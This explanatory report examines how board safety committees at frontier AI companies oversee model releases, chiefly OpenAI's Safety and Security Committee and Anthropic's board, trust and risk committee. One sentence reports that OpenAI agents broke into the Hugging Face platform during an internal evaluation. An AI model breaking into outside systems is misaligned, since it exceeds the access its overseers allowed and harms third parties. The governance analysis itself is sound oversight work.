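# Board safety committees at frontier AI companies: what directors are told, and to whom the safety executive reports

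## Boards, committees and reporting lines

A board safety committee is a group of directors that a company's full board assigns to oversee safety, sometimes with the power to stop a release. Several developers of the most capable AI models have such a committee or something like it. OpenAI's is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. Many of the directors on these bodies lack the technical training to check an AI safety assessment unaided. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, the members of its safety and risk committee were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

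Most of what these directors know about a model's dangers comes from the company's own staff. What they learn therefore depends heavily on the safety executive, and on whether that person speaks to the directors or only to the chief executive. The safety executive is the senior employee responsible for assessing and reporting the company's AI risks, whatever their job title.

### What a board does and what it leaves to managers

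A company's board is made up of directors, whom shareholders usually elect. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, which apply to Anthropic and many other American companies, the business runs "by or under the direction of" the board. In a large company, managers mostly run the business under the board's direction. They hire people, build products and decide when to sell them. Directors meet a handful of times a year. They choose the chief executive, approve the strategy and the biggest transactions, and oversee the rest.

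Managers normally decide whether to release a new model, unless the board has reserved that decision for itself. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a board has done so. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked who at Anthropic has the last word on releasing a powerful but dangerous model. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law replied that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board.

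According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, directors owe the company and its stockholders duties of loyalty and care, and courts defer to the business judgment of directors who meet both. Under the Delaware Code, a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's officers or employees is "fully protected". The same protection covers reliance on outside experts if the director reasonably believes the matter is within the expert's competence and the company chose the expert with reasonable care. So a director who cannot read a capability evaluation may lawfully rely on a summary by someone who can. If the summary is wrong, the director will often have broken no duty, though courts also recognise a duty of oversight that limits how passive a board may be.

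### Committees, charters and independence

A board can delegate part of its work to a committee of one or more directors. In Delaware, the committee may use any of the board's powers that the board's resolution or the bylaws give it, except that it cannot change the bylaws or approve matters on which stockholders must vote. The board sets out the committee's task, powers, membership and meetings in a charter. The charter, or whatever resolution or legal agreement serves the same purpose, is the place to check whether a safety committee can halt a release, because the committee's name doesn't establish its powers.

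Bank regulation offers a fairly demanding example of what a charter and the rules around it can contain. The Federal Reserve's *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023) apply to American bank holding companies with $100 billion or more in assets. Each must have a committee devoted solely to risk, with a written charter. The committee must meet at least quarterly, keep records of its risk decisions and review regular reports from the chief risk officer, the bank's nearest equivalent of a safety executive. At least one member must have experience managing risk at a large, complex financial firm.

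An independent director is not an executive of the company and has no tie to it that would compromise their judgment, though the exact test depends on the rule. Securities Lawyer 101's *When is a NYSE and NASDAQ Director independent?* describes two of these tests. The New York Stock Exchange requires the board to affirmatively determine that the director has no material relationship with the company. Nasdaq requires that the director not be an executive officer or employee, and have no relationship that in the board's opinion would interfere with independent judgment. Both tests leave much to the board's judgment. The Federal Reserve is stricter about the chair of a bank's risk committee, who must not have worked for the company in the past three years or belong to the immediate family of anyone who was an executive officer in that time.

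Some companies are also exempt from parts of the exchange rules. Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" because the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of financially disinterested trustees, can appoint and remove a majority of its directors. KSL reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, the chief executive's sister, on the committee that handles nominations.

None of these tests measures what a director knows. A retired general or a pharmaceutical executive may be independent of an AI company and still have no source of information about its models except the people they oversee.

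### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both public benefit corporations, a type of for-profit company that names one or more public benefits in its founding document. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions require directors of these companies to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated public benefit, whereas directors' decisions in an ordinary Delaware corporation must ultimately serve stockholder value. A public benefit corporation's board therefore has a stronger legal basis than an ordinary corporation's board for delaying a profitable model because it might help someone build a weapon.

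But the form gives directors latitude and does little to compel them. The public benefit does not create a duty to members of the public. When a decision involves the balance, the law treats directors as having met their duties to the company and its stockholders if the decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only stockholders who own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less, can sue to enforce the balance. Anthropic listed in November 2026 and expected a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, so the $2 million threshold applies to it.

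The Delaware Court of Chancery first ruled on these duties on 29 July 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) describes the case, in which stockholders sued over a financing that would take investors from roughly 25% of a private company to nearly 85%. The court held that directors must balance the three interests even in a sale of control, rather than simply get the best price. It then dismissed the claims under the statutory protection, reading the "sound judgment" phrase to exclude only decisions that amount to corporate waste. The case did not involve AI, and a single trial-court ruling on a financing offers little guidance for a dispute over a model release. Still, the ruling leaves the requirement that decisions be "informed" as one of the few meaningful limits on the protection, so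 the content of a safety briefing matters legally as well as practically.

### From test to release

After a model finishes training, evaluators first measure its dangerous capabilities, such as whether it can find and exploit software flaws or guide a novice through making a pathogen. Some evaluators work for the company, while others come from outside. Anthropic lists the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the research organisation METR among the outside groups that have tested its models. Information can be lost even at this stage, because a test records only what the evaluators managed to draw out of the model. A low score may reflect limited capabilities or inadequate testing, and a short testing period makes it harder to tell which.

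A safety team then writes an assessment comparing the results with the company's frontier safety framework, its written policy for assessing severe risks from its models and deciding what to do about them. Examples include Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Thresholds make decisions easier to take and to check, but they also reduce a range of uncertain results to a single verdict. "Below High" can describe a model that fell far short of the threshold or one that the team struggled to classify.

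At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections, and according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership makes the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate, as Sharma (2026) describes the policy in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*. Sharma, who works on AI standards, asks readers to imagine making such a decision when customers already have a delivery date, the company has reserved the computing capacity, and the finance chief can see a shortfall coming that quarter. Under those conditions, an assessment can soften without anyone lying, because an objection can become a caveat in one draft and disappear from the next.

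Directors may be briefed before or after a model's release. OpenAI announced in its 2024 *Update on safety and security practices* that company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The people who make the release decision therefore also describe it to those who oversee it. Anthropic shares its Risk Reports with the board and the trust every three to six months. These published reports assess the overall catastrophic risk from its models and whether the benefits justify that risk. Their schedule may not match the dates when models go on sale.

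Communication is also a problem at this last step. DSIT, the British government's science and technology department, has warned that poor communication between technical experts and directors can leave "critical gaps in accountability". The warning concerned cyber security, whose specialists have been explaining their work to boards for much longer than AI evaluators have.

A direct reporting line from the safety executive to the directors helps only with information that is lost or distorted after it reaches the executive. JPMorgan had both a board risk committee and a chief risk officer in 2012, when a flawed trading strategy in its London investment office lost $6 billion. According to Bank Director's *Do risk committees and chief risk officers make banks safer*, chief executive Jamie Dimon told the Senate that the London office, which had its own risk staff, had misinformed senior management.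 Dimon had an obvious interest in blaming people below him, but if he was right, the information was wrong well before anyone had to decide what to tell the board.

### Being informed, being consulted, approving and stopping

OpenAI's framework gives the SSC "oversight" of leadership's decisions. Oversight can mean at least four things. Management might inform directors of what it has decided or is about to decide. It might ask for their view beforehand but be free to go ahead regardless. It might need their approval before it acts. Or directors might have the power to stop a release, which goes ahead unless they object.

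Anthropic's board ordinarily receives the Risk Report without having to approve it. Both the board and the trust must approve the report when the case for proceeding rests on marginal risk (the risk a company's model adds to what other developers' models already create) rather than absolute risk. Accounts differ on how far the case must rest on marginal risk before approval is required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, which covers the February 2026 version of the policy, says even partial reliance is enough, while Sharma, writing in October, describes a case that relies on it heavily. The difference matters because a company can nearly always point to a competitor's model. At OpenAI, Stokel-Walker reports, a 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general lets the SSC halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

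Directors can keep a model off the market by withholding approval or by using a power to stop its release, but the two work differently when directors are unsure, badly briefed or slow. If a release needs their approval, it waits until they decide, whereas if they can only stop it, it goes ahead unless they learn of the problem and act in time. Under Delaware's default rules, a committee of two acts only when both members attend and agree, so one doubtful member could withhold approval but could not order a halt alone.

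Sharma also proposes that boards specify who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what must change before work restarts and who may override it, with the reasons for any override recorded before the release. He would have the finance chief model a 90-day delay before the launch to find out whether the company could afford one. These are one commentator's proposals, and he offers no evidence that companies that adopt them behave differently. But the financial exercise would show something a charter cannot, which is whether a veto would be so expensive that no director would use it.

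### Two kinds of reporting line

"Reporting to" someone can mean sending them information, or it can mean that they set one's pay and decide whether one keeps the job. Most employees report to the same boss in both senses, but a safety executive may not. A company that says its head of safety "reports to the board" may mean only that the head of safety sends the board information.

An executive with a standing line has a permanent right and duty to report to the committee, whether or not the chief executive permits or invites it. Under dual reporting, an executive answers to both the chief executive and a board committee.

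Suppose an invented company, Northmere, is about to release a model. Its safety executive has found that the model writes working malware more often than its predecessor, and she wants six more weeks of testing. The chief executive thinks two are enough. If she reports only to him, he presents the results to the committee, and the directors may see only a slide that describes cyber risk as "elevated but managed". If she also has a standing line to the committee, she attends every meeting by right, can write to the chair between meetings, and tells the directors herself that she wants six weeks. Part of the meeting may be a private session without the chief executive or other managers. But he still sets her bonus and can dismiss her. Under full dual reporting, the committee would also review her work, and he could not cut her pay or remove her without its consent. In all three arrangements,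 he can still release the model after two weeks unless the committee has the power to stop him.

Dual reporting is ordinary practice in large American banks. The Federal Reserve rule requires the chief risk officer to report directly to both the risk committee and the chief executive, and federal regulations use the same wording for certain savings and loan holding companies. The bank must also ensure that the officer's pay is consistent with an objective assessment of the bank's risks. The rule does not specify who sets that pay, so a bank could comply while leaving the chief executive with much of the leverage he has at Northmere. Delaware law would allow an AI company to go further. The bylaws or the board set the terms on which officers are chosen and hold office, so a board could keep the sole power to appoint and remove a safety executive.

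Anthropic has an anonymous channel for staff to report possible breaches of its safety commitments. This channel depends on an employee deciding that something has gone wrong, whereas a standing reporting line to the board also gives directors the routine, ambiguous results that nobody would report as a complaint.

### Three views of who should answer to whom

One view is that the chief executive should decide and the board should oversee, because a single person who knows the whole business can weigh safety against everything else and take the blame for the result. A second view is that the chief executive should run the company but the safety executive should also answer to the board's safety committee, because directors cannot oversee safety if everything they know about it comes from the chief executive. A third view is that only outside checks are enough, because everyone inside the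 company, including its directors, depends on it for information and has some stake in its success.

The disagreement is partly about whether non-specialist directors can judge the evidence at all. If they cannot, a direct line to the safety executive may simply replace dependence on one insider with dependence on another, which would support the first and third views over the second. The disagreement is also about whether bad news reaches directors under present arrangements. Defenders of the chief executive's authority can answer that a sensible chief executive wants the board to hear bad news early, but advocates of dual reporting doubt that this remains true when a launch date is near.

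Better briefings may not be enough, because directors who understand the evidence and receive it in time may still not act on it. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that many of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She added that outsiders struggle to judge how well such companies are governed, because the law does not require them to publish very much.

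## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The SSC began in 2024 as an advisory group that included OpenAI's chief executive. Within four months, OpenAI had removed him and given the committee a say over releases. A year later, two state attorneys general made the committee's powers a condition of letting OpenAI restructure. Outsiders can now read much of what the committee is allowed to do, but they know far less about how it uses those powers.

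### From an advisory group to an oversight committee

OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on 28 May, shortly after starting to train its next major model. Four directors led the committee: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined in June. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes.

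Five senior employees also had seats: the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. OpenAI promised to consult outside experts too, including the former cybersecurity officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin. The directors therefore served alongside the people responsible for safety testing. But those employees' boss was also a member, so the committee was a poor setting for them to tell directors that he was wrong.

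As a result of the 90-day review, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published on 16 September, announced that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed, while Altman and Taylor left. The employees also lost their seats, and by November 2025 the committee consisted of four directors. Delaware law allows a board to delegate its powers only to directors, so a committee with power over releases could hardly have kept employees as full members. Still, the change removed the safety executives along with the chief executive, and the directors now depended on others to arrange their contact with the safety executives.

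The new committee, "along with the full board", would oversee model launches and have the authority to delay a release until OpenAI had addressed safety concerns. That wording does not specify whether the committee could delay a release alone or needed the rest of the board, including Altman, to agree. The board set out the committee's authorities in a written consent of 15 September 2024, which may resolve the question, but OpenAI has not published it.

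### The agreements with California and Delaware

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. A charity controlled OpenAI, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, so their objection could have stopped the plan or tied it up in court. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, here "all of humanity". OpenAI's first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After pressure from Jennings and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control and accepted the conditions recorded in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October. Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection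 the next day on largely similar terms.

Paragraph 9 of the memorandum keeps the SSC as "a committee of the NFP, not the PBC", meaning the nonprofit Foundation and not the commercial company. The Foundation has no stockholders, and its directors owe their duties to the public and to its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Investors who dislike a delay therefore have no vote on who sits on the SSC, although they could threaten the commercial board seats that some of its members also hold. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), a two-thirds vote of stockholders can remove the commercial company's directors, but investors other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of them in any 12 months.

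Paragraph 8 requires the commercial company's directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The usual balancing of interests in a public benefit corporation does not apply to these issues. The same rule covers every decision that SSC members make in that role. A director therefore cannot lawfully defend a hasty release by pointing to the revenue that a delay would cost.

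The rule constrains directors less than it appears to, because a director who believes humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals can still vote for speed and cite the mission as the reason. The memorandum also does little to define a safety and security issue, beyond including whatever the committee decides is one. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of critics that audits OpenAI's compliance with the agreements, has asked the company to publish its own interpretation.

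Two clauses give the committee its power over releases, but they may describe different procedures. Paragraph 9 requires a contract between the Foundation and the commercial company to give the committee "an effective approval right, consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization". Paragraph 11 confirms that the committee can require mitigation measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". Under an approval right, the company would need the committee's approval before each release, whereas under a power to halt, it could proceed unless the committee intervened. The contract presumably specifies which procedure applies, but it isn't public, and outsiders cannot check what "current practice" was.

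Paragraph 11 adds that the committee may act even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". This may be the most useful phrase in the document for a non-specialist director. It lets the committee hold a model back because the testing period was too short or because nobody could explain an odd result, provided the committee learns of these problems. Without it, executives could answer any objection by showing that the model had stayed below the company's own "High" or "Critical" thresholds, and the directors would have to win a technical argument against the people who ran the tests.

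The clause is less clear about unreleased models. The committee oversees "model development and deployment", but the most severe measure the memorandum names is halting a release. The memorandum does not say whether the committee can stop a training run or an internal test. This omission matters more than it might have seemed to in 2025, because OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation in July 2026.

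Paragraph 10 requires the committee's chair to sit on the Foundation's board and not on the commercial company's. The memorandum names Kolter as the first chair under the new structure. He has "full observation rights" at all meetings of the commercial board and its committees. He is also entitled to everything regularly shared with that board and any further information it gets about safety and security. He can therefore hear the board discuss launch dates and revenue, but he cannot vote. Paragraph 10 doesn't entitle him to information that the commercial board never receives, such as a worrying result that executives keep from it.

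Paragraph 13 could fill some of that gap. The commercial company must give the Foundation, free of charge, the services and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, including access to research, models and employees. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could presumably use this right, through the Foundation, to question safety staff, see raw test results or borrow engineers to check them, but the directors have to know what to ask for. Neither the memorandum nor Delaware's summary provides a standing reporting line from a safety executive to the committee.

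### What the attorneys general can find out

OpenAI must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change to the commercial company's mission, a weakening of the Foundation's rights to appoint directors or a move of either headquarters out of the state. It must also give advance notice of "any material changes to the SSC's authority", but the memorandum sets no minimum period for this. OpenAI must promptly send California the contract containing the approval right and any material amendments to it, which seems to allow an amendment to take effect before officials see it. Delaware's attorney general is entitled to advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

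These provisions don't let an attorney general veto changes to the committee, but notice gives the state time to object, negotiate or sue. Neither party can end the memorandum alone, and San Francisco's Superior Court would hear any dispute over it. Not For Private Gain argued in its 2025 statement that the attorneys general could also intervene if the committee, for commercial reasons, failed to stop a dangerous release, because the Foundation's directors would then have breached their duties to the public. Enforcement would then not depend on large stockholders, who may well have wanted the release.

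To use any of this, the states need to know what is happening inside the company. California can meet members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year and senior people from the commercial company every quarter. The memorandum does not require the SSC to meet state officials, so officials asking about a model's safety may hear mostly from the management that also briefs the SSC.

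### How the committee works

OpenAI promised the committee regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models, reports on monitoring after release and "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams, in addition to leadership's briefings on major releases. Early on, the committee reviewed the launch criteria and safety results for o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI also said that the committee would approve a single framework setting out what a model must achieve before launch. The SSC therefore helps set the rules and can go beyond them in a particular case.

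"Regular engagement" could mean a monthly meeting at which the head of safety speaks freely, or a presentation that the chief executive's office has edited. OpenAI has not said how often the committee meets, which staff attend, who decides what they present, or whether the committee sees them in private session.

Kolter has described a broad remit for the committee. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, an Associated Press interview that *Fortune* carried, he said that "we're not just talking about existential concerns here" (O'Brien, 2025). He listed agents that accidentally leak data, the security of model weights (the numerical values that determine how a model behaves), help with bioweapons and cyberattacks, and the effects of chatbots on people's mental health. He also said that the agreements with the two states largely confirmed powers the committee already had, including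 the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or modified a release because its proceedings were confidential.

In May 2026, Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk brought over the company's change of structure. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by requesting more data before its final review, and that the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

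This is the best public evidence that the committee affects releases. Kolter was under oath, though he was testifying in a case where signs of an active nonprofit helped OpenAI's defence. He did not identify the models in the passages that the coalition cites. Without knowing how long the delays lasted or what changed during them, outsiders can't tell whether the committee forced a costly decision or management readily agreed to wait a few days. He also described requesting delays, whereas the memorandum refers to requiring measures. The lack of pushback may mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has not yet asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse. The requests for data are more encouraging, because they suggest that the directors do not simply accept the first briefing they get.

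The committee's ability to check a briefing depends partly on whether it has staff. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode and a persistent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. Ten months later, he and his co-authors in the Not For Private Gain coalition found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the commercial company. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly for grantmaking and general operations, and it still had no chief executive. OpenAI may have assigned employees to the SSC without announcing it. If so, they would presumably depend on the commercial company for their pay and careers, unless the Foundation had arranged otherwise.

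A shortage of money would not explain the lack of staff. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) valued the Foundation's 26% stake in the company at $130 billion, and paragraph 13 entitles the Foundation to personnel at no cost. But OpenAI has not disclosed a budget for the committee, and it is unclear whether the SSC still uses Joyce, Carlin or any other outside adviser.

OpenAI published the recommendations from the first 90-day review, but it does not publish the committee's minutes or the reasons for its decisions. The memorandum requires the commercial company to report publicly at least once a year on progress toward its mission. That report does not have to mention the SSC, and the first one had not appeared when the coalition published its audit in September 2026.

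### Members and the overlap between the boards

As of December 2026 the committee appears to have five members. The newest is Paul Christiano, a researcher who led alignment work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. The OpenAI Foundation announced his appointment in September, and there are no reports of membership changes since he joined. Kolter was still chair in the latest detailed account of the committee's leadership, which Stokel-Walker published on 19 November.

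| Member | Background | Joined the committee | Role on the commercial board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | Machine learning professor, Carnegie Mellon University | By September 2024 | Observer |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | May 2024 | Director |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | May 2024 | Director |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired US Army general | June 2024 | Director |
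| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | September 2026 | Non-voting observer |

Christiano also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from all model evaluations and all matters involving OpenAI. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said he was encouraged that the other SSC members took the issue seriously, but urged the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders cannot readily judge the SSC this way while its decisions stay confidential.

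The main objection to this arrangement is that the Foundation is supposed to control the commercial company, yet the two boards have mostly the same members. Before Christiano arrived, the coalition Not For Private Gain counted ten Foundation directors, nine of whom also sat on the commercial board. It said that six of the ten, including Altman, had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run Nubank and BNY, two banks that are OpenAI customers. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

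Directors with two roles may find it hard to remember which one they are performing. They may weigh stockholders' returns when deciding a product's price, but must disregard those returns if the next item is the product's safety. The Foundation's own financial interests could also align with investors'. It holds a warrant that brings it more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and the coalition argued in 2025 that this could bias the SSC toward speed. Directors who sit only on the Foundation's board would still have that incentive, although the money would go to a charity and not to them.

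OpenAI can point to several safeguards. The mission-only rule applies to safety decisions on both boards, so the directors' legal duty should be the same in both meetings. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties, though the commercial company's chief compliance officer helps deliver it. Kolter and Christiano have no vote on the commercial board. When announcing Christiano's appointment, the OpenAI Foundation said its governance was "stronger with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", and that the work of the two attorneys general had strengthened the framework. But OpenAI did not respond when the news organisation CalMatters asked for details of other safeguards for the Foundation's independence, according to Route Fifty.

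Delaware required at least two Foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, to be off the commercial board within a year of the restructuring. With Christiano's arrival, he and Kolter meet that requirement. California, however, asks for "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair, which on a strict reading might mean someone who was already a director in October 2025.

The SSC is less exposed to the objection than the Foundation's full board. Altman is not on it, and D'Angelo is the only member among the six directors whose commercial ties the coalition listed. The coalition listed him because Quora's chatbot platform is a major OpenAI customer. Three of the committee's five members also sit on the commercial board. Some overlap may help, since directors who see the company's launch plans and finances are harder to surprise. But if the committee decides by simple majority, those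 three can approve a release that both Kolter and Christiano want to stop, and under OpenAI's present practice the public might never learn of the disagreement.

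## Board oversight at Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

OpenAI has concentrated its directors' safety powers in one committee. Anthropic divides comparable powers among its board, a small board committee and an outside trust, and leaves most release decisions to two executives. The safety frameworks that Google, Meta and Microsoft published in 2025 also give those decisions to executives.

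### Anthropic's safety and risk committee

KSL reported in October that the committee's two members are Vas Narasimhan, the Novartis chief executive, and Chris Liddell, the former White House official. Narasimhan is a physician-scientist, and Anthropic credits him with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. He therefore knows what it is like to hold a product back until the evidence is good enough, although in his industry a government regulator makes the final decision.

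Neither Narasimhan nor Liddell is an Anthropic executive. The Long-Term Benefit Trust appointed Narasimhan. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous forum author loops (2026) infers by elimination that the Trust also appointed Liddell. If so, both members owe their seats to the trustees, which is a better starting point for independence than depending on the founders' votes.

The committee's powers are much less clear. KSL's story names the members but does not describe what they can do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out who decides about dangerous models, assigns tasks to the full board and the trust but mentions no board committee. Any power to stop a release would have to come from the committee's charter or a board resolution.

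The committee could still be useful without that power, because two directors can read a long risk assessment more closely than a full board usually does. They could also press for a board vote. But Narasimhan also runs a large drug company, and the policy gives the two directors no staff of their own and no right to meet the company's evaluators.

### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gets its power over the board from Class T, a special class of shares that the company added to the usual public benefit corporation form (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trust would gain board seats in stages, as time passed and the company raised more money.

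The trust now controls four of seven seats. On 7 October 2026, according to loops, Narasimhan, Liddell and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings held three of them. The fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Common stockholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, and preferred stockholders had elected Yasmin Razavi.

Anthropic announced in April that the trust's appointees had become a majority of the board. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston quoted that announcement when he asked whether the trust really elects most directors. Kreps's departure left a seat empty, and the trust's appointees were then three of six directors. According to loops, the chief executive breaks a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the vote. If the trust's three directors had voted to delay a model that summer and the other three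 had voted against, Amodei, the chief executive, could have decided the vote.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust's directors as a majority of the "authorized" members, a count that includes vacant seats. The trustees can restore their working majority by filling the vacancy, so they are partly responsible for its loss.

The stock market listing changed who elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold a single Class F share through Founder LLC. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of these three directors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which draws on November's revised prospectus, reports that the public's Class A shares together carry the remaining 49.9%.

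Each founder who stays in Founder LLC has one vote on how to use the share, and a majority of them directs it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Four of the seven founders can therefore outvote every outside investor, but Dario Amodei, who is one of the seven, cannot do this alone.

Investors who dislike a costly delay cannot vote out the directors who ordered it. But the board is supposed to oversee the founders, whose votes fill three of its seats, so the arrangement protects directors much less from management than from the stock market.

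The Class F share may remain in place for a long time. If Founder LLC has fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic redeems the share for nothing, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, KSL reports, which would make it harder for new owners to replace the directors quickly.

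### What the trust cannot do

The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. The trust generally has no vote on other stockholder matters and no share in the profits, and it does not manage the company.

The trustees' power to choose directors suits a lasting disagreement about Anthropic's direction better than a dispute over an imminent release. If they believed that Anthropic was about to release a model too early, in most cases they would have to persuade the directors, or remove the trust's own appointees and choose others who would order a delay or replace the chief executive. That could easily take until after the launch.

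According to loops, Anthropic must tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as a transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares.

The trust is also not fully independent of the company. Trustees serve one-year terms, and existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with the company", as Anthropic said when Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, became a trustee. In early October, the agreement that governs the trust was still private, as was a voting agreement that might oblige the trust to choose directors in a particular way. loops presumed, but could not confirm, that some large majority of stockholders could dissolve the trust.

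Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders vote through Class E shares, which he says Anthropic allots almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. If he is right, the trustees' control is secure only while the founders and employees disagree or choose not to use their votes. The founders would still need the employees' support, which is a real obstacle because some employees may worry more about a dangerous release than the trustees do.

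Mowshowitz also thought the trust looked like a good governance body, "not an AI safety body". The prospectus describes the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. But a former central banker and a chair whose career was in global health will need others to explain an evaluation to them, as the directors do. The trust adds little oversight if the trustees and directors learn everything from the same briefing.

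### What reaches the board and the trust

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 8 July 2026, sets out how a Risk Report reaches the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company's specialists assess the risks and write a draft, which colleagues check for weak methods and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders to comment too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer send the report to the board and the trust only after approving it, and they include their decisions and the internal feedback.

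The feedback may be the most valuable part of the package for a non-specialist director. Staff comments can reveal that an evaluator thought a test was too easy or a conclusion overstated, while a finished report usually gives only one view. The policy does not require that directors receive every comment in its original form, so a summary might be enough. A director who receives the objections, even in summary, can ask how the authors answered them.

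At least 200 employees must also receive the unredacted report. Until July, Anthropic promised it to all staff with regular clearance, who now get a minimally redacted version. Anthropic attributed the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some information. With 200 readers, it would still be hard to hide that a report was seriously misleading.

Timing is a bigger problem, because Anthropic does not have to produce a Risk Report for each new model. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model. For a comparable model used only inside the company, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks. The policy does not require Anthropic to give directors either analysis before the model goes into use.

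The board must receive some other documents:

- Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals for security and other safety work. The trust gets this too.
- A quarterly update on reports of possible breaches of the policy, including those that the company could not substantiate.
- Prompt notice of any substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk.

If an employee's complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The policy does not otherwise guarantee that an employee's concern will reach a director without first passing through an executive.

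In April 2026, version 3.2 of the policy strengthened the trust's position. According to Anthropic (2026), it formalised a requirement to brief the trustees regularly on model training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analyses. It also let them request an outside review of a Risk Report and gave them the power to approve the company's choice of reviewers. The policy contains no matching promise of regular briefings on these subjects for the board, even though the board has the legal authority to direct the company. Anthropic may well brief its directors regularly anyway.

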